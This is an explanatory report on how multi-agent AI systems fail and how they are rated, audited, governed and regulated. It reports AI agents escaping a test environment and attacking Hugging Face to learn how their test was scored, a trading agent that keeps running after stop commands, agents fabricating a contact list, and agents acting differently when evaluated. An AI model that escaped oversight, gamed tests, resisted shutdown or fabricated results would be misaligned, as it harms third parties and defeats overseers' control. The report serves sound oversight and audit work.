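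Reporting also depends on who notices an incident and chooses to disclose it. The public learned of the July break-in because Hugging Face disclosed it, five days before OpenAI disclosed its own involvement. The message boards that had appeared in training since May became public only later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. The number of disclosures would therefore rise after July even if the rate of incidents had stayed the same. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more cases of agents defying their developers' or users' intentions, and wants companies to log such cases systematically.

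Missing logs tend to make a systemic failure look local. A record of one agent's actions may show the bad decision but not the message that prompted it. METR saw only one agent's record from before the package store was rebuilt, so it could say little about how the earlier message board had developed. During the July attack, resets of the agents' working environments also erased parts of some records. An assessor who has only one side of an exchange should write "path unknown", because classifying a failure as "local" also requires evidence.

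Counting by incident also distorts the picture. A simple database would give one row each to the cancelled gym booking and the attack on Hugging Face, so half of these failures would be systemic. But about 700 of the 701 agents involved took part in the systemic one. Both figures are correct, but a company deciding how much to invest in isolating its agents would draw different conclusions from them.

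Public records could overstate the systemic share of all failures, even while missing many individual systemic failures. Newspapers are more likely to cover a swarm of agents than an assistant that enters the wrong sum on an invoice. The gym case became national news because it was strange, not because it was serious. Most small local errors probably never reach a database.

Each record should also include the number of agents that failed, the versions of any shared models and tools, and a link to any parent event. The 300 firms' reports would then remain separate records of harm, each linked to the supplier's update, and an analyst could count either 300 firms or one update. To calculate a rate, the analyst would also need to know how many agents were running and how much work they did, which incident databases do not usually record.

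## Rating severity and planning an audit

Incident records show which failures have happened. An organisation also has to judge which failures could happen in its own system, how bad they would be, and whether its controls would stop them. It can rate severity, but most ratings rest on assumptions about links, limits and shutdown controls, and checking those assumptions requires an audit.

### What a severity rating should include

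Impact is the harm that one failure causes, such as injuries or lost money or data. Likelihood is how often the failure will probably happen in a given period. Reversibility is how much of the harm someone can undo, and how quickly. A rating should also include the blast radius, which is how many people and systems the failure affects.

The retailer's twelve refund agents show why these should stay separate. Suppose each wrong refund costs $80 and the agents make ten isolated mistakes a month, for a loss of $800. A false note might enter the shared memory only once in five years, but if it leads each agent to pay 50 wrong refunds a day for three days, the retailer loses $144,000. If it recovers half, the remaining $72,000 averages $1,200 a month over five years. The two monthly averages are similar, but a retailer that easily absorbs $800 every month may struggle with $72,000 in one week.

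Likelihood is usually the least certain of the four, because most agent systems are too new to have a long record. Reversibility often, but not always, depends on how soon somebody notices the failure. The retailer can still ask customers to return money after three days, but the assistant that cancelled a stranger's gym booking could not undo it even immediately.

### OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System

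The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) turns some of these considerations into a score from 0 to 10. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams already use to rate software flaws, and adds an "uplift" for what the agent can do:

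uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The inputs work as follows:

- The factor sum adds up ten ratings of 0, 0.5 or 1. They cover autonomy, tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, lasting memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents, and self-modification.
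- The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical.
- The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones that somebody has validated.

A score of 9 or more is critical, 7 to 8.9 is high, and 4 to 6.9 is medium.

In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attacker sends a crafted message to a customer-facing agent, which passes it on and causes cascading errors in the agents behind it. The flaw has a CVSS score of 7.1, the factors add up to 8, and the threat multiplier is 0.97. The uplift is therefore 2.9 × 0.8 × 0.97, or 2.25. With no effective defences, the AIVSS score is 9.35, which rounds to 9.4, a critical rating.

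#### How far the score reflects spread

Spread between agents affects the score in two places. The first is the CVSS 4.0 rating for impact on "subsequent systems", which is separate from the rating for impact on the vulnerable system. OWASP tells assessors to consider everything the compromised agent can reach through tools, delegation and messages. The second is the factor for interaction with other agents, which has a small effect. Lowering it from 1 to 0 in the example would reduce the score only from 9.4 to 9.1.

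Neither input is a count of agents. The rubric gives 0.5 for limited coordination with one or two known agents and 1 for complex orchestration or swarms, so a team of a dozen agents and a team of a thousand could both score 1.

Common-cause failures have even less influence on the score. In OWASP's supply chain example, an attacker plants malicious code in an open-source library, and the CVSS part records no impact on subsequent systems. Only the interaction factor reflects that many agents may use the library. It adds about 0.07 points to a score of 9.7, partly because the score is already close to the maximum. An emergent failure may not be scorable at all, since the two rival pricing agents that drove up a price, for example, had no vulnerability to enter into the formula.

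The threat multiplier also suits attacks better than accidents. If the cascade in OWASP's example could start only by accident and nobody had yet seen it happen, an assessor might set the multiplier to 0.5. That would lower the score to 8.3, even though the harm to the downstream agents would be the same.

The mitigation factor affects the score most. Strong defences would bring the 9.4 down to 6.3, a bigger change than all ten agent factors can make together. Because strong defences multiply the score by 0.67, no flaw with them can score above 6.7, so none can be rated worse than medium. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work. It also tells assessors to assume weak defences unless they can demonstrate otherwise, so an auditor should ask for that demonstration before accepting a medium rating.

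AIVSS is still useful for deciding which known flaws to deal with first, if assessors respect its limits. OWASP advises them to compare severity bands instead of decimals and never to average scores. When a flaw has a low CVSS score but a large uplift, OWASP recommends restricting the agent, because patching the flaw would barely reduce the risk. Assessors should also record how many agents are within reach and how reversible the harm is, since the formula has no factor for either.

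### How US bank examiners rate agents

Bank supervisors in the United States start from an agent's use rather than from a flaw in it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), the bulletin that introduced the framework, takes its title from the US government's new name for AI.

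The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers, based on the principle that controls can become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify a use by those consequences, how much agency it transfers to the system, and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The simple agent might therefore need tighter limits on its autonomy, more direct supervision and more independent validation.

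Dependence between systems can also affect a severity rating. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists "interdependencies" among the factors a bank could consider, along with reversibility, financial impact, autonomy and the scope of permissions. An examiner could therefore give an agent a higher rating because one agent relies on another, but neither examiners nor banks are required to do so. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework is a resource for examiners, that it creates no new expectations, and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves with it.

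Rating each use separately can hide a shared cause of failure. A bank might have forty low-risk uses that all run on one model, and the OCC's framework does not require the bank to add up the risk across them. However, Morrison Foerster includes "concentrations" among the things a bank may report internally, which would give managers a chance to notice the shared model.

Two additional rules would help such a scheme catch systemic failures. The first would give an agent the same rating as the most consequential agent that relies on its output without an independent check. In an example from OWASP, an attacker makes a minor warehouse agent report a false shortage, and a central planning agent responds by diverting stock from other sites, which causes real shortages. Rated on its own, an agent that only reports stock levels would probably get a low rating. The second rule would also rate all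 uses that share a model or supplier as a group, as if they had all failed on the same day.

### An audit in six steps

The steps below start with single agents and end with the whole system, because a failure in the connected system is much easier to interpret once the auditor knows how each agent behaves alone. NIST's planned overlays may eventually supply a standard list of controls to test, but an auditor can follow these steps without them.

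#### 1. List the agents, links and shared suppliers

The auditor asks for a register that lists every agent's owner, purpose, model version, tools, permissions and memory, and the people or agents that may give it work. The register should come with a diagram of the links between agents, including shared files, and a list of suppliers that more than one agent depends on.

A register written for the audit is weak evidence by itself, so the auditor should compare it with a month of network traffic, the credentials in use and the suppliers' invoices. Any agent or link that appears in any of these sources but not in the register is a finding.

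A complete register describes the system on one day only. It cannot rule out links that agents create later, as the OpenAI agents did when they set up message boards, or show which customers have since started sending their own agents.

#### 2. Test each agent alone

For each agent, the auditor needs the test cases, the number of repetitions, every failure, and the exact versions of the model, instructions and tools. Averages are not enough, because an agent with a 99% success rate can still cause rare events that could do serious harm. Morrison Foerster notes that monitoring may also need to cover such events.

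The auditor should also ask for a sample of the agent's ordinary work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so good test results may not carry over to daily use. Even an agent that performs equally well in both can fail when it works with other agents. In the misbooked flight case, the chatbot and the booking agent would probably each have passed if evaluated alone.

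#### 3. Test the connected system

The agents now work together on complete tasks, with the same permissions, suppliers and workload as in normal operation. The six agencies expect small, unnoticed incompatibilities between closely coupled components to cause failures. For example, the sales and warehouse agents read 03/04 as different dates, a mismatch that a single test order with an ambiguous date would have exposed.

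The auditor should ask for the full record of each run, including the messages between agents. An auditor who checked only the results would have missed the vendor's agent disclosing confidential information, because the final $24,000 settlement was correct. If outside agents take part, the organisation has to simulate them, so a pass shows only that the system can handle the simulated behaviour.

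#### 4. Inject faults and measure their reach

In fault injection, testers introduce an error on purpose and watch how the system responds. They might plant a false statement, remove a field from a message, delay a reply or disconnect a tool. They should inject errors into each agent in turn, because an error in a central agent can spread much further than one at the edge. To test for a common-cause failure, they give all the agents the same faulty model version or input at once.

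For each trial, the auditor wants to know how many agents relied on the fault, how long it took to detect, and how much work people had to correct afterwards. The auditor can also use the measured number of recipients that accept a fault to calculate R.

A clean result is weak evidence unless it comes from many trials. If a fault does not spread in any of 30 trials, the true chance of spread could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It takes about 300 clean trials to lower that upper limit to 1%. Even then, the result applies only to the type of fault tested.

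#### 5. Test shutdown and recovery

The auditor should watch someone stop the system, preferably at short notice. OWASP describes a trading agent that misreads a prompt, makes unauthorised trades and keeps running despite software commands to stop, until staff disconnect it from the network. A stop control should therefore work from outside the agent, for example by cancelling its credentials or cutting its connection. The test should also cover sub-agents and queued actions, which may continue after the main agent stops.

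Recovery takes longer to test. In the refund case, recovery would include the clean-up described earlier and restarting the agents from a clean memory. The OCC's framework suggests that banks may test recovery arrangements for their more consequential uses, including the fallback processes that keep the business running and the external agents that reach the bank through its own channels.

Good evidence includes a timed record of the drill, a list of anything that kept running, and a comparison of the restored data with a known good copy. A successful drill shows that people can stop the system, but not that they will recognise when they should. In June 2026, OpenAI's security staff traced suspicious activity to a test run and advised that the run did not need to stop.

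#### 6. Reconstruct a chain of decisions from the logs

The auditor picks about ten completed actions and asks someone who did not build the system to trace each one back to the original request, using only the logs. For every step, the logs should record what the agent received, which model version it ran, which tools it called, what it passed on and whose authority it used. The test is stronger if it includes a few runs from the fault injection, because the auditor already knows where the error began in those runs.

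In one of OWASP's scoring examples, a defect that loses log entries across several parallel agents scores only 5.3 under CVSS but 8.3 under AIVSS.

When an attacker takes over a trusted agent, as in the agencies' procurement scenario, even complete logs look normal, so the auditor should compare them with a record the agents cannot change, such as a bank statement.

### Can benchmark scores replace some of these tests?

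Suppliers often offer scores on public safety benchmarks as evidence. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 such benchmarks from 2023 to 2026. It found that together they cover many kinds of risk, but that the number of risks a benchmark covers often overstates how deeply it tests them. Most of the benchmarks run in restricted, simulated environments, and they focus more on outside pressure, such as attacks, than on problems that arise within the agent.

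The researchers then ran twelve models through four benchmarks to see whether the same models ranked safest on each. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings match and 0 when they show no agreement overall. W was 0.10, below the average of 0.25 expected from four unrelated rankings, so the study found no sign that a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on the others.

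The four tests covered harmful requests, hidden instructions in outside content, and agents that break constraints to reach a goal. A model can resist one of these and be vulnerable to another, so different results don't mean that the benchmarks are wrong. But a supplier can choose a benchmark that makes its model look good. An auditor should ask which other benchmarks the supplier ran and what each one measured.

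None of the four tests covered risks between agents, so comparing them doesn't show how well benchmarks agree on those risks. Li and colleagues treat collusion, cascading failures and leaks between agents as dangers that single-agent tests cannot predict. Reid and colleagues say their recommended controls depend on filling gaps in method, including in multi-agent evaluation. Benchmark scores can therefore support the second step of the audit, but they can't replace the third or fourth.

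### Choosing what to test with STPA

An auditor can't test every interaction in even a small system, and so needs a way to find the dangerous ones. The six agencies recommend system-theoretic approaches, because analysing single components is not enough when agents are linked. The best-known approach is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed for complex systems such as aircraft. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, which can happen even when every component works as specified.

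Suppose a company uses two agents to pay its suppliers. The approval agent checks invoices and tells the payment agent which ones to pay, and the payment agent instructs the bank.

Analysts begin with the losses the company wants to avoid. Here, the company could lose money, or a supplier could go without money it is owed. They then name the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses:

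- The system pays an invoice that the company does not owe, or has already paid.
- The system pays the wrong account.
- A valid invoice stays unpaid after its due date.

The next step is to draw the control structure, which shows who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. A finance manager sets limits for both agents and can suspend them. The approval agent sends approvals and cancellations to the payment agent, which sends payment orders to the bank. The bank sends confirmation back to the payment agent, which reports the status to the approval agent.

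Analysts then take each order and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA provides four possibilities.

| How an order can be unsafe | Approval agent: "approve" | Payment agent: "pay" |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | Never approves a valid invoice | Does not pay an approved invoice |
| It causes a hazard | Approves an invoice the company has already paid | Pays an account whose details changed after approval |
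| It comes too early, too late or out of order | Approves before the goods arrive | Pays after a cancellation |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | Leaves a recurring approval in force after the contract ends | Keeps retrying after the bank has accepted the payment |

Finally, analysts look for realistic ways each unsafe order could come about. Suppose the bank is slow to confirm a payment. The payment agent receives no confirmation within a minute and reports "not completed", as its instructions require. The approval agent treats this as a failed payment and issues a new approval with a new reference number. Because the reference number is new, the payment agent pays again, and an hour later the bank confirms both payments.

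Both agents followed their instructions, so this would be an emergent failure, and testing either agent alone would probably not reveal it. The analysis leads to requirements that a tester can check:

1. The payment agent must report "unknown" separately from "failed".
2. An invoice must keep the same reference number through every approval.
3. Ordinary software between the payment agent and the bank must reject a second payment with the same reference.
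4. The finance manager must be able to suspend payments without relying on either agent.

Testers can also use each requirement to choose a fault to inject. To test the first three, they can delay the bank's confirmation by an hour and check that the supplier receives only one payment.

STPA produces scenarios without probabilities, so it cannot show how often the bank will be slow. It also depends on an accurate diagram. If the approval agent can reach the bank through a forgotten credential, the analysis will miss that path unless the inventory includes it.

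Researchers have started to apply STPA to AI agents. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius used it on a published safety argument for a hypothetical agent working inside an AI company, and concluded that it could identify causes that less structured methods may miss. This was an exercise on paper, so it is not evidence that STPA reduces failures in deployed systems.

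#### CAST, for use after an incident

Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) applies the same ideas to a failure that has already happened. Investigators draw the control structure as it was when the failure happened, then ask what each person, agent and organisation in it was supposed to control, what information they had, and why their decision made sense at the time.

After a double payment, investigators in an ordinary review might conclude that the payment agent paid twice and should check more carefully. Investigators using CAST would also ask why the status message had no value for "unknown", who approved that design, and whether the finance manager could have seen both payments before the bank completed them. For the break-in at Hugging Face, they would examine why the staff who advised against stopping the test in June thought that advice was reasonable. They might find missing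 information or unclear authority, which retraining the agents would not fix.

### Are system-level audits worth the cost?

Such audits can be expensive and still leave most interactions untested. With twelve agents, five types of fault and 30 trials per test, testing one fault at a time takes 1,800 runs. Testing every combination of two faults in different agents takes 49,500, and some failures occur only when three faults combine. A new model version may then make many of the results out of date.

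The objection is a good reason not to audit every system in full, but a weaker reason to audit none. Under OCC's framework, examiners should adjust their work to the consequences, autonomy and complexity of each use, and an auditor can adjust the six steps in the same way.

| Rating | Example | Suitable depth |
|---|---|---|
| Low | An agent drafts internal notes, and no other agent relies on them | Inventory, tests of the agent alone and a small sample of logs |
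| Medium | Refund agents work under a payout limit, and staff can recover most mistakes | All six steps, with single faults in the best-connected agents and in shared inputs |
| High | Agents approve and make large payments | All six steps and STPA, with single faults in every agent, selected pairs of faults and a repeat after each major change |

This only works if the ratings account for dependence. Otherwise, the warehouse agent that reports stock levels would get the lightest audit even though a central planner acts on everything it reports.

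When agents belong to different organisations, access as well as cost can limit an audit. According to Reid and colleagues, the available controls and the people who can use them change once a company no longer governs every agent. The company's auditor may have no right to see a partner's logs or inject faults into a partner's agent. More testing on the company's own side cannot fully make up for that, so it becomes more important to limit what an outside agent can trigger.

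Such limits also partly address the critic's point about untested interactions, because a cap on payments reduces the loss even if nobody foresaw the sequence that led to it. If a company cannot afford the audit that a high rating requires, it can change how it uses the agents until a lower rating is justified, for instance by having them prepare payments that a person then sends. The six agencies are more cautious and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

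## Who must act on local and systemic failures

An audit may reveal a fault that the company has no power to repair. Its power to repair faults depends on which of the three situations introduced earlier its agents operate in. Reid and colleagues treat these situations as tiers: singular governance (one organisation governs every agent), federated governance (several organisations accept the same rules) and open environments (no central authority governs the agents). A company's tier depends on where it chooses to operate its agents, not on how advanced its technology is.

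Four governance practices become harder from one tier to the next:

- Attribution assigns causal responsibility for an outcome to agents and to the people or organisations behind them.
- Authorisation ensures that each agent acts with a mandate from such a person or organisation.
- Oversight keeps agents' activity visible to people who can interpret it and intervene.
- Evaluation establishes whether the agents and the whole system are fit for purpose, before and during use.

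### One organisation governs every agent

In this tier, the company can act on all four practices. Attribution can still fail because the logs are incomplete, the decisive step is hard to identify even in complete logs, or no decisive step exists. Better records help with the first two problems. Tracing an action to a person can fail separately, for instance when several employees share one service account or the log omits whom the agent was serving. Reid and colleagues note that mature identity standards can already close these gaps, so a company has no technical excuse for being unable to name the person behind an action.

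The company can narrow an agent's authority at each handoff and recheck permissions just before each privileged action, since someone may have revoked them during a long job. When a supervising agent stops, its sub-agents should stop too. Time limits and a cap on the number of sub-agents contain any that keep running.

Oversight is harder because people work more slowly than agents. Suppose each of the retailer's twelve refund agents makes 40 decisions an hour, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check each one. Together the agents make 480 decisions an hour and one reviewer can check 120, so the retailer needs four reviewers working without breaks. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load per reviewer. Above that limit, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The retailer can also add known errors to the queue to measure how many the reviewers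 catch.

Even an operator with full control of its platform may not repair a failure quickly. In the AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest, agents built on several companies' models share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list, until a person ended the search. AI Digest later banned o3 after months of similar fabrications. It could do this only because it ran the platform, and the ban had no effect anywhere else.

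### Several organisations share rules

Under shared rules, each organisation still controls its own agents but has to rely on agreements with its partners to manage theirs. The new risks come from partners whose incentives differ from its own and whose agents it cannot inspect. In *When AI agents interact*, a summary for Australian businesses, Solomon (2026) advises organisations to agree on safeguards, monitoring and escalation points before their agents start to interact.

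If the sales and warehouse agents that read 03/04 as different dates belong to different firms, neither firm can reconstruct the mistake from its own logs, so such an agreement should require both to keep records and share them after an incident. It should also cover authorisation, because the warehouse can verify that an order came from the sales firm's agent but has to trust that firm's assurance that someone authorised it. Finally, it should provide for a joint test, which would probably expose the ambiguous date but needs both firms' consent.

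A platform that hosts both agents could keep a common log, verify identities and suspend an agent that misbehaves. The firms should settle in advance who may require a suspension, because a platform that earns a fee on each order has a reason to delay.

### No one governs the whole

In an open environment, it is sensible for companies to distrust other agents by default. Solomon gives the example of an agent that searches websites for the best price on materials. The agents it meets may belong to honest sellers or to attackers, and it shares no rules with them and can't check whom they represent. Solomon advises companies to assume that such an agent might be attacked, manipulated or incompatible with the others, to limit what it can access internally, and to have it use agreed technical standards. A company could also narrow the task, for example by letting the agent collect prices but not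 accept offers.

Participants can provide some governance voluntarily by adopting common standards and building public infrastructure such as identity registries. These measures make honest agents easier to recognise but don't oblige malicious agents to register.

The table shows how a company's reach shrinks across the tiers.

| Practice | One organisation | Shared rules | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
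| Attribution | Own logs and agent identities | Also needs partners' logs | May end at an unknown counterparty |
| Authorisation | Can check every handoff | Partners vouch for their own agents | Must treat outside requests as untrusted |
| Oversight | Can stop any agent | Can stop its own agents and escalate the rest | Can only restrict or disconnect its own agents |
| Evaluation | Can test the whole system | Can run joint tests if partners agree | Has to simulate outside agents |

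The tiers describe control over interactions between agents, so they are less informative about common-cause failures. The retailer governs all twelve refund agents but depends on the supplier to fix the model they run on.

### What the EU AI Act requires of model providers

The EU's AI Act places duties on some of those suppliers. Its systemic-risk rules apply to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, these providers must:

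- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories to its safety and security chapter write a framework for managing systemic risk and give the AI Office a report on each model. They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks.

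The Code sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident. Providers have two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved.

The Code lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems among the model tendencies that can be sources of systemic risk. But the provider assesses these as tendencies of its own model. It might test whether copies of the model collude in a simulated market, but it doesn't have to test the mix of agents that different companies will later use in a real market.

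Some systemic failures can therefore fall outside these duties. One example is the cascade described earlier, among agents that run on a modest model. Another is a common-cause failure that comes from a shared tool whose maker provides no model. A third is an emergent failure in which each model behaves as documented and the harm stays below the Act's threshold for a serious incident.

The Act may not cover failures during testing, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. This exclusion could matter for the July break-in, where about 95% of the OpenAI agents involved ran on an internal model. Signatories to the Code agree to consider risks throughout a model's life, including its development, so they may have obligations under the Code even where it is arguable whether the Act applies.

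The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems could fill some of these gaps, because they depend on how a company uses a system and not on how capable the underlying model is. They cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and require risk management, logs, human oversight and reports of serious incidents. In July 2026, however, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The duties for providers of the most capable models remain in force, so for at least another year the Act will subject those models to much closer scrutiny than the systems that companies build from them.

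### Supervisors who already watch a whole system

Financial regulators have long had to consider failures that affect many firms at once. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026), which coordinates financial authorities for the G20, published a consultation report on AI in June 2026 with "a menu of 12 sound practices" that institutions could apply. The practices cover subjects such as board oversight, choice of models, human oversight and cyber risk, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). The FSB strongly encourages boards and senior managers to refer to the practices, but Orrick notes that they are not an international standard and were not developed for the risks of frontier models. The FSB released the finished guidance in October, still with 12 practices, as Lai (2026) reported in *FSB releases guidance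 for responsible AI adoption*.

The practices mainly help each institution manage its own AI, but the June report recognises that "multiple AI agents may interact in unanticipated ways". In *Response to Consultation*, Ramasamy quotes this line and asks for more detail on handoffs between agents, where components that are sound on their own can work badly together.

The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* highlights another part of the June report, which accepts that people cannot continuously monitor agents at scale and suggests using AI to monitor AI. This could relieve overloaded reviewers. But models often share mistakes, so a supervisor would need to know which models the monitors run on.

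Supervisors may not have that information yet. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board found that many financial authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI-related vulnerabilities and had trouble collecting data, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities* (2025).

#### Does agent trading need a market-wide stop?

In the speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) asks whether supervisors can observe and contain what many firms' agents do together. Agents that respond similarly to the same trigger could amplify price swings when markets are under stress. One possible response is a guardrail, such as a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would "limit or stop trading market-wide" if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

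A circuit breaker pauses trading once prices fall by a set amount. US stock exchanges, for example, generally stop for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index drops 7% below the previous day's close. Such a rule suits emergent failures because it can take effect before anyone finds a defective agent. If each firm relied only on its own kill switch, many firms might withdraw from the market at once and leave too few buyers, which could make the fall worse.

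A market-wide stop interrupts sound firms along with faulty ones, and agents with the same instructions may resume selling when trading reopens. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), participants said that agents may shorten decision times so much that kill switches and circuit breakers struggle to keep up, and some worried that a kill switch could accidentally disrupt critical functions.

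Breeden raised the market-wide stop only as a question. Trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, though Breeden warned that this could change quickly. The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank on simulations to find out which design features of agents cause herding. The results could show whether changing the agents would work better than stopping the market.

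Breeden wants authorities to treat common-cause failures, which disrupt many firms at once, as more likely than before, and to improve the stress tests that measure their effects. Breeden also raises the possibility of systems that would let one institution take over another's basic functions, as Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme has done since 2022. Another possibility in the speech is requiring key firms to keep completely separate backup systems. A backup helps most if it doesn't depend on the model or supplier that failed.

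### Would anyone notice the same fault at many firms?

Current reporting rules would probably miss many common-cause failures, because they are generally based on the amount of harm in one incident or at one firm. In the earlier example, a model update led 300 firms to refund cash when they should have given store credit. Unless the losses amounted to serious harm to property, none of these refunds would be a serious incident under the AI Act. The supplier might notice a pattern in customers' complaints, but Article 55 would not require it to report the pattern.

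Finance has stricter rules, but a fault shared by many firms can also go unreported if each firm stays below the reporting thresholds. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to report major technology incidents. Its criteria include the number of clients affected, the duration, the data lost and an economic impact above €100,000. If the 300 firms were banks that lost €40,000 each, the total would be €12 million, but no bank would meet the economic criterion. If their incidents met too few of the other criteria, the supervisor would receive no mandatory reports.

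California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it could have qualified only under a narrower category for models that deceive their developer to evade its controls.

Model suppliers are the obvious place to collect reports of a shared fault, because one supplier may serve all the affected firms. A better rule would count harm across a supplier's customers and require a report when either the total harm or the number of affected firms passes a threshold. Customers would need a simple way to report wrong outputs to the supplier, and a reason to do so. Shared tools would need a similar rule, because the duties for model providers may not apply to the tools' makers.

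An emergent failure is even harder to report, because someone has to recognise that the harm came from an interaction between agents. If two firms' pricing agents push up a price, each firm may see only normal trading. A report doesn't require a defective agent, since the AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to harm "directly or indirectly".

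### Responsibility when no agent is at fault

An agent cannot pay compensation, and threats of dismissal or liability don't deter it. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend naming in advance a party who answers for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails that constrain it. Accountability can attach to a role, such as the system's owner or the person who approves its use, so it doesn't depend on finding a decisive step after a failure.

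This works best when one company governs the whole system. In the double-payment example from the audit section, the approval agent and the payment agent both followed their instructions, but the company can still hold the owner of the payment process responsible for a design that lacked an "unknown" status.

When the agents belong to different firms, a contract can serve a similar purpose. The sales and warehouse firms could agree that an order is valid only in a standard date format, and that whoever sends or accepts another format pays for the mistake. Without such a term, each firm can truthfully say that its agent worked as designed. Breeden identifies the same problem in payments made by agents, where regulators and industry have yet to settle who is liable for wrong or fraudulent transactions.

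In open environments, the parties may have no contract and must rely on general law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. Suppose a home heating agent and an energy supplier's agent each follow their rules but together switch off the heating during a frost, and the pipes burst. A court could find the heating agent defective if its maker should have foreseen that interaction. If both makers are liable, the householder can claim the full amount from either.

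The directive covers personal injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. Shoppers who overpaid because two pricing agents reacted to each other would have to rely on other areas of law, such as competition law, which may require evidence that the sellers coordinated.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court over the July break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and created a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people.

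A central claim of California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, deliberately left out safeguards during testing, and missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. In an August letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), a group of state attorneys general had already written that OpenAI failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated.

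OpenAI replied that it had investigated the break-in openly, commissioned an independent report, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) also quotes its objection that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". This argument could help OpenAI in court if no laboratory has solved the problem, since OpenAI may then have done as well as could reasonably be expected. But it also makes the problem difficult to call unforeseeable.

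Whether the failures were foreseeable depends largely on how specific the prediction has to be. Probably nobody could have foreseen that agents would set up message boards and attack Hugging Face to learn how their test was scored. It was much easier to foresee that agents trained to attack software might leave a weak test environment and harm someone else. The case for foreseeability is also stronger for the July attack than for the first unauthorised message in May, because by July OpenAI staff had noticed unauthorised internet access and message-board activity.

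The number of incidents is also in dispute. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta accuses the company of refusing to give details of the rest. Some of the undisclosed cases may be minor, but outsiders can't tell without the details.

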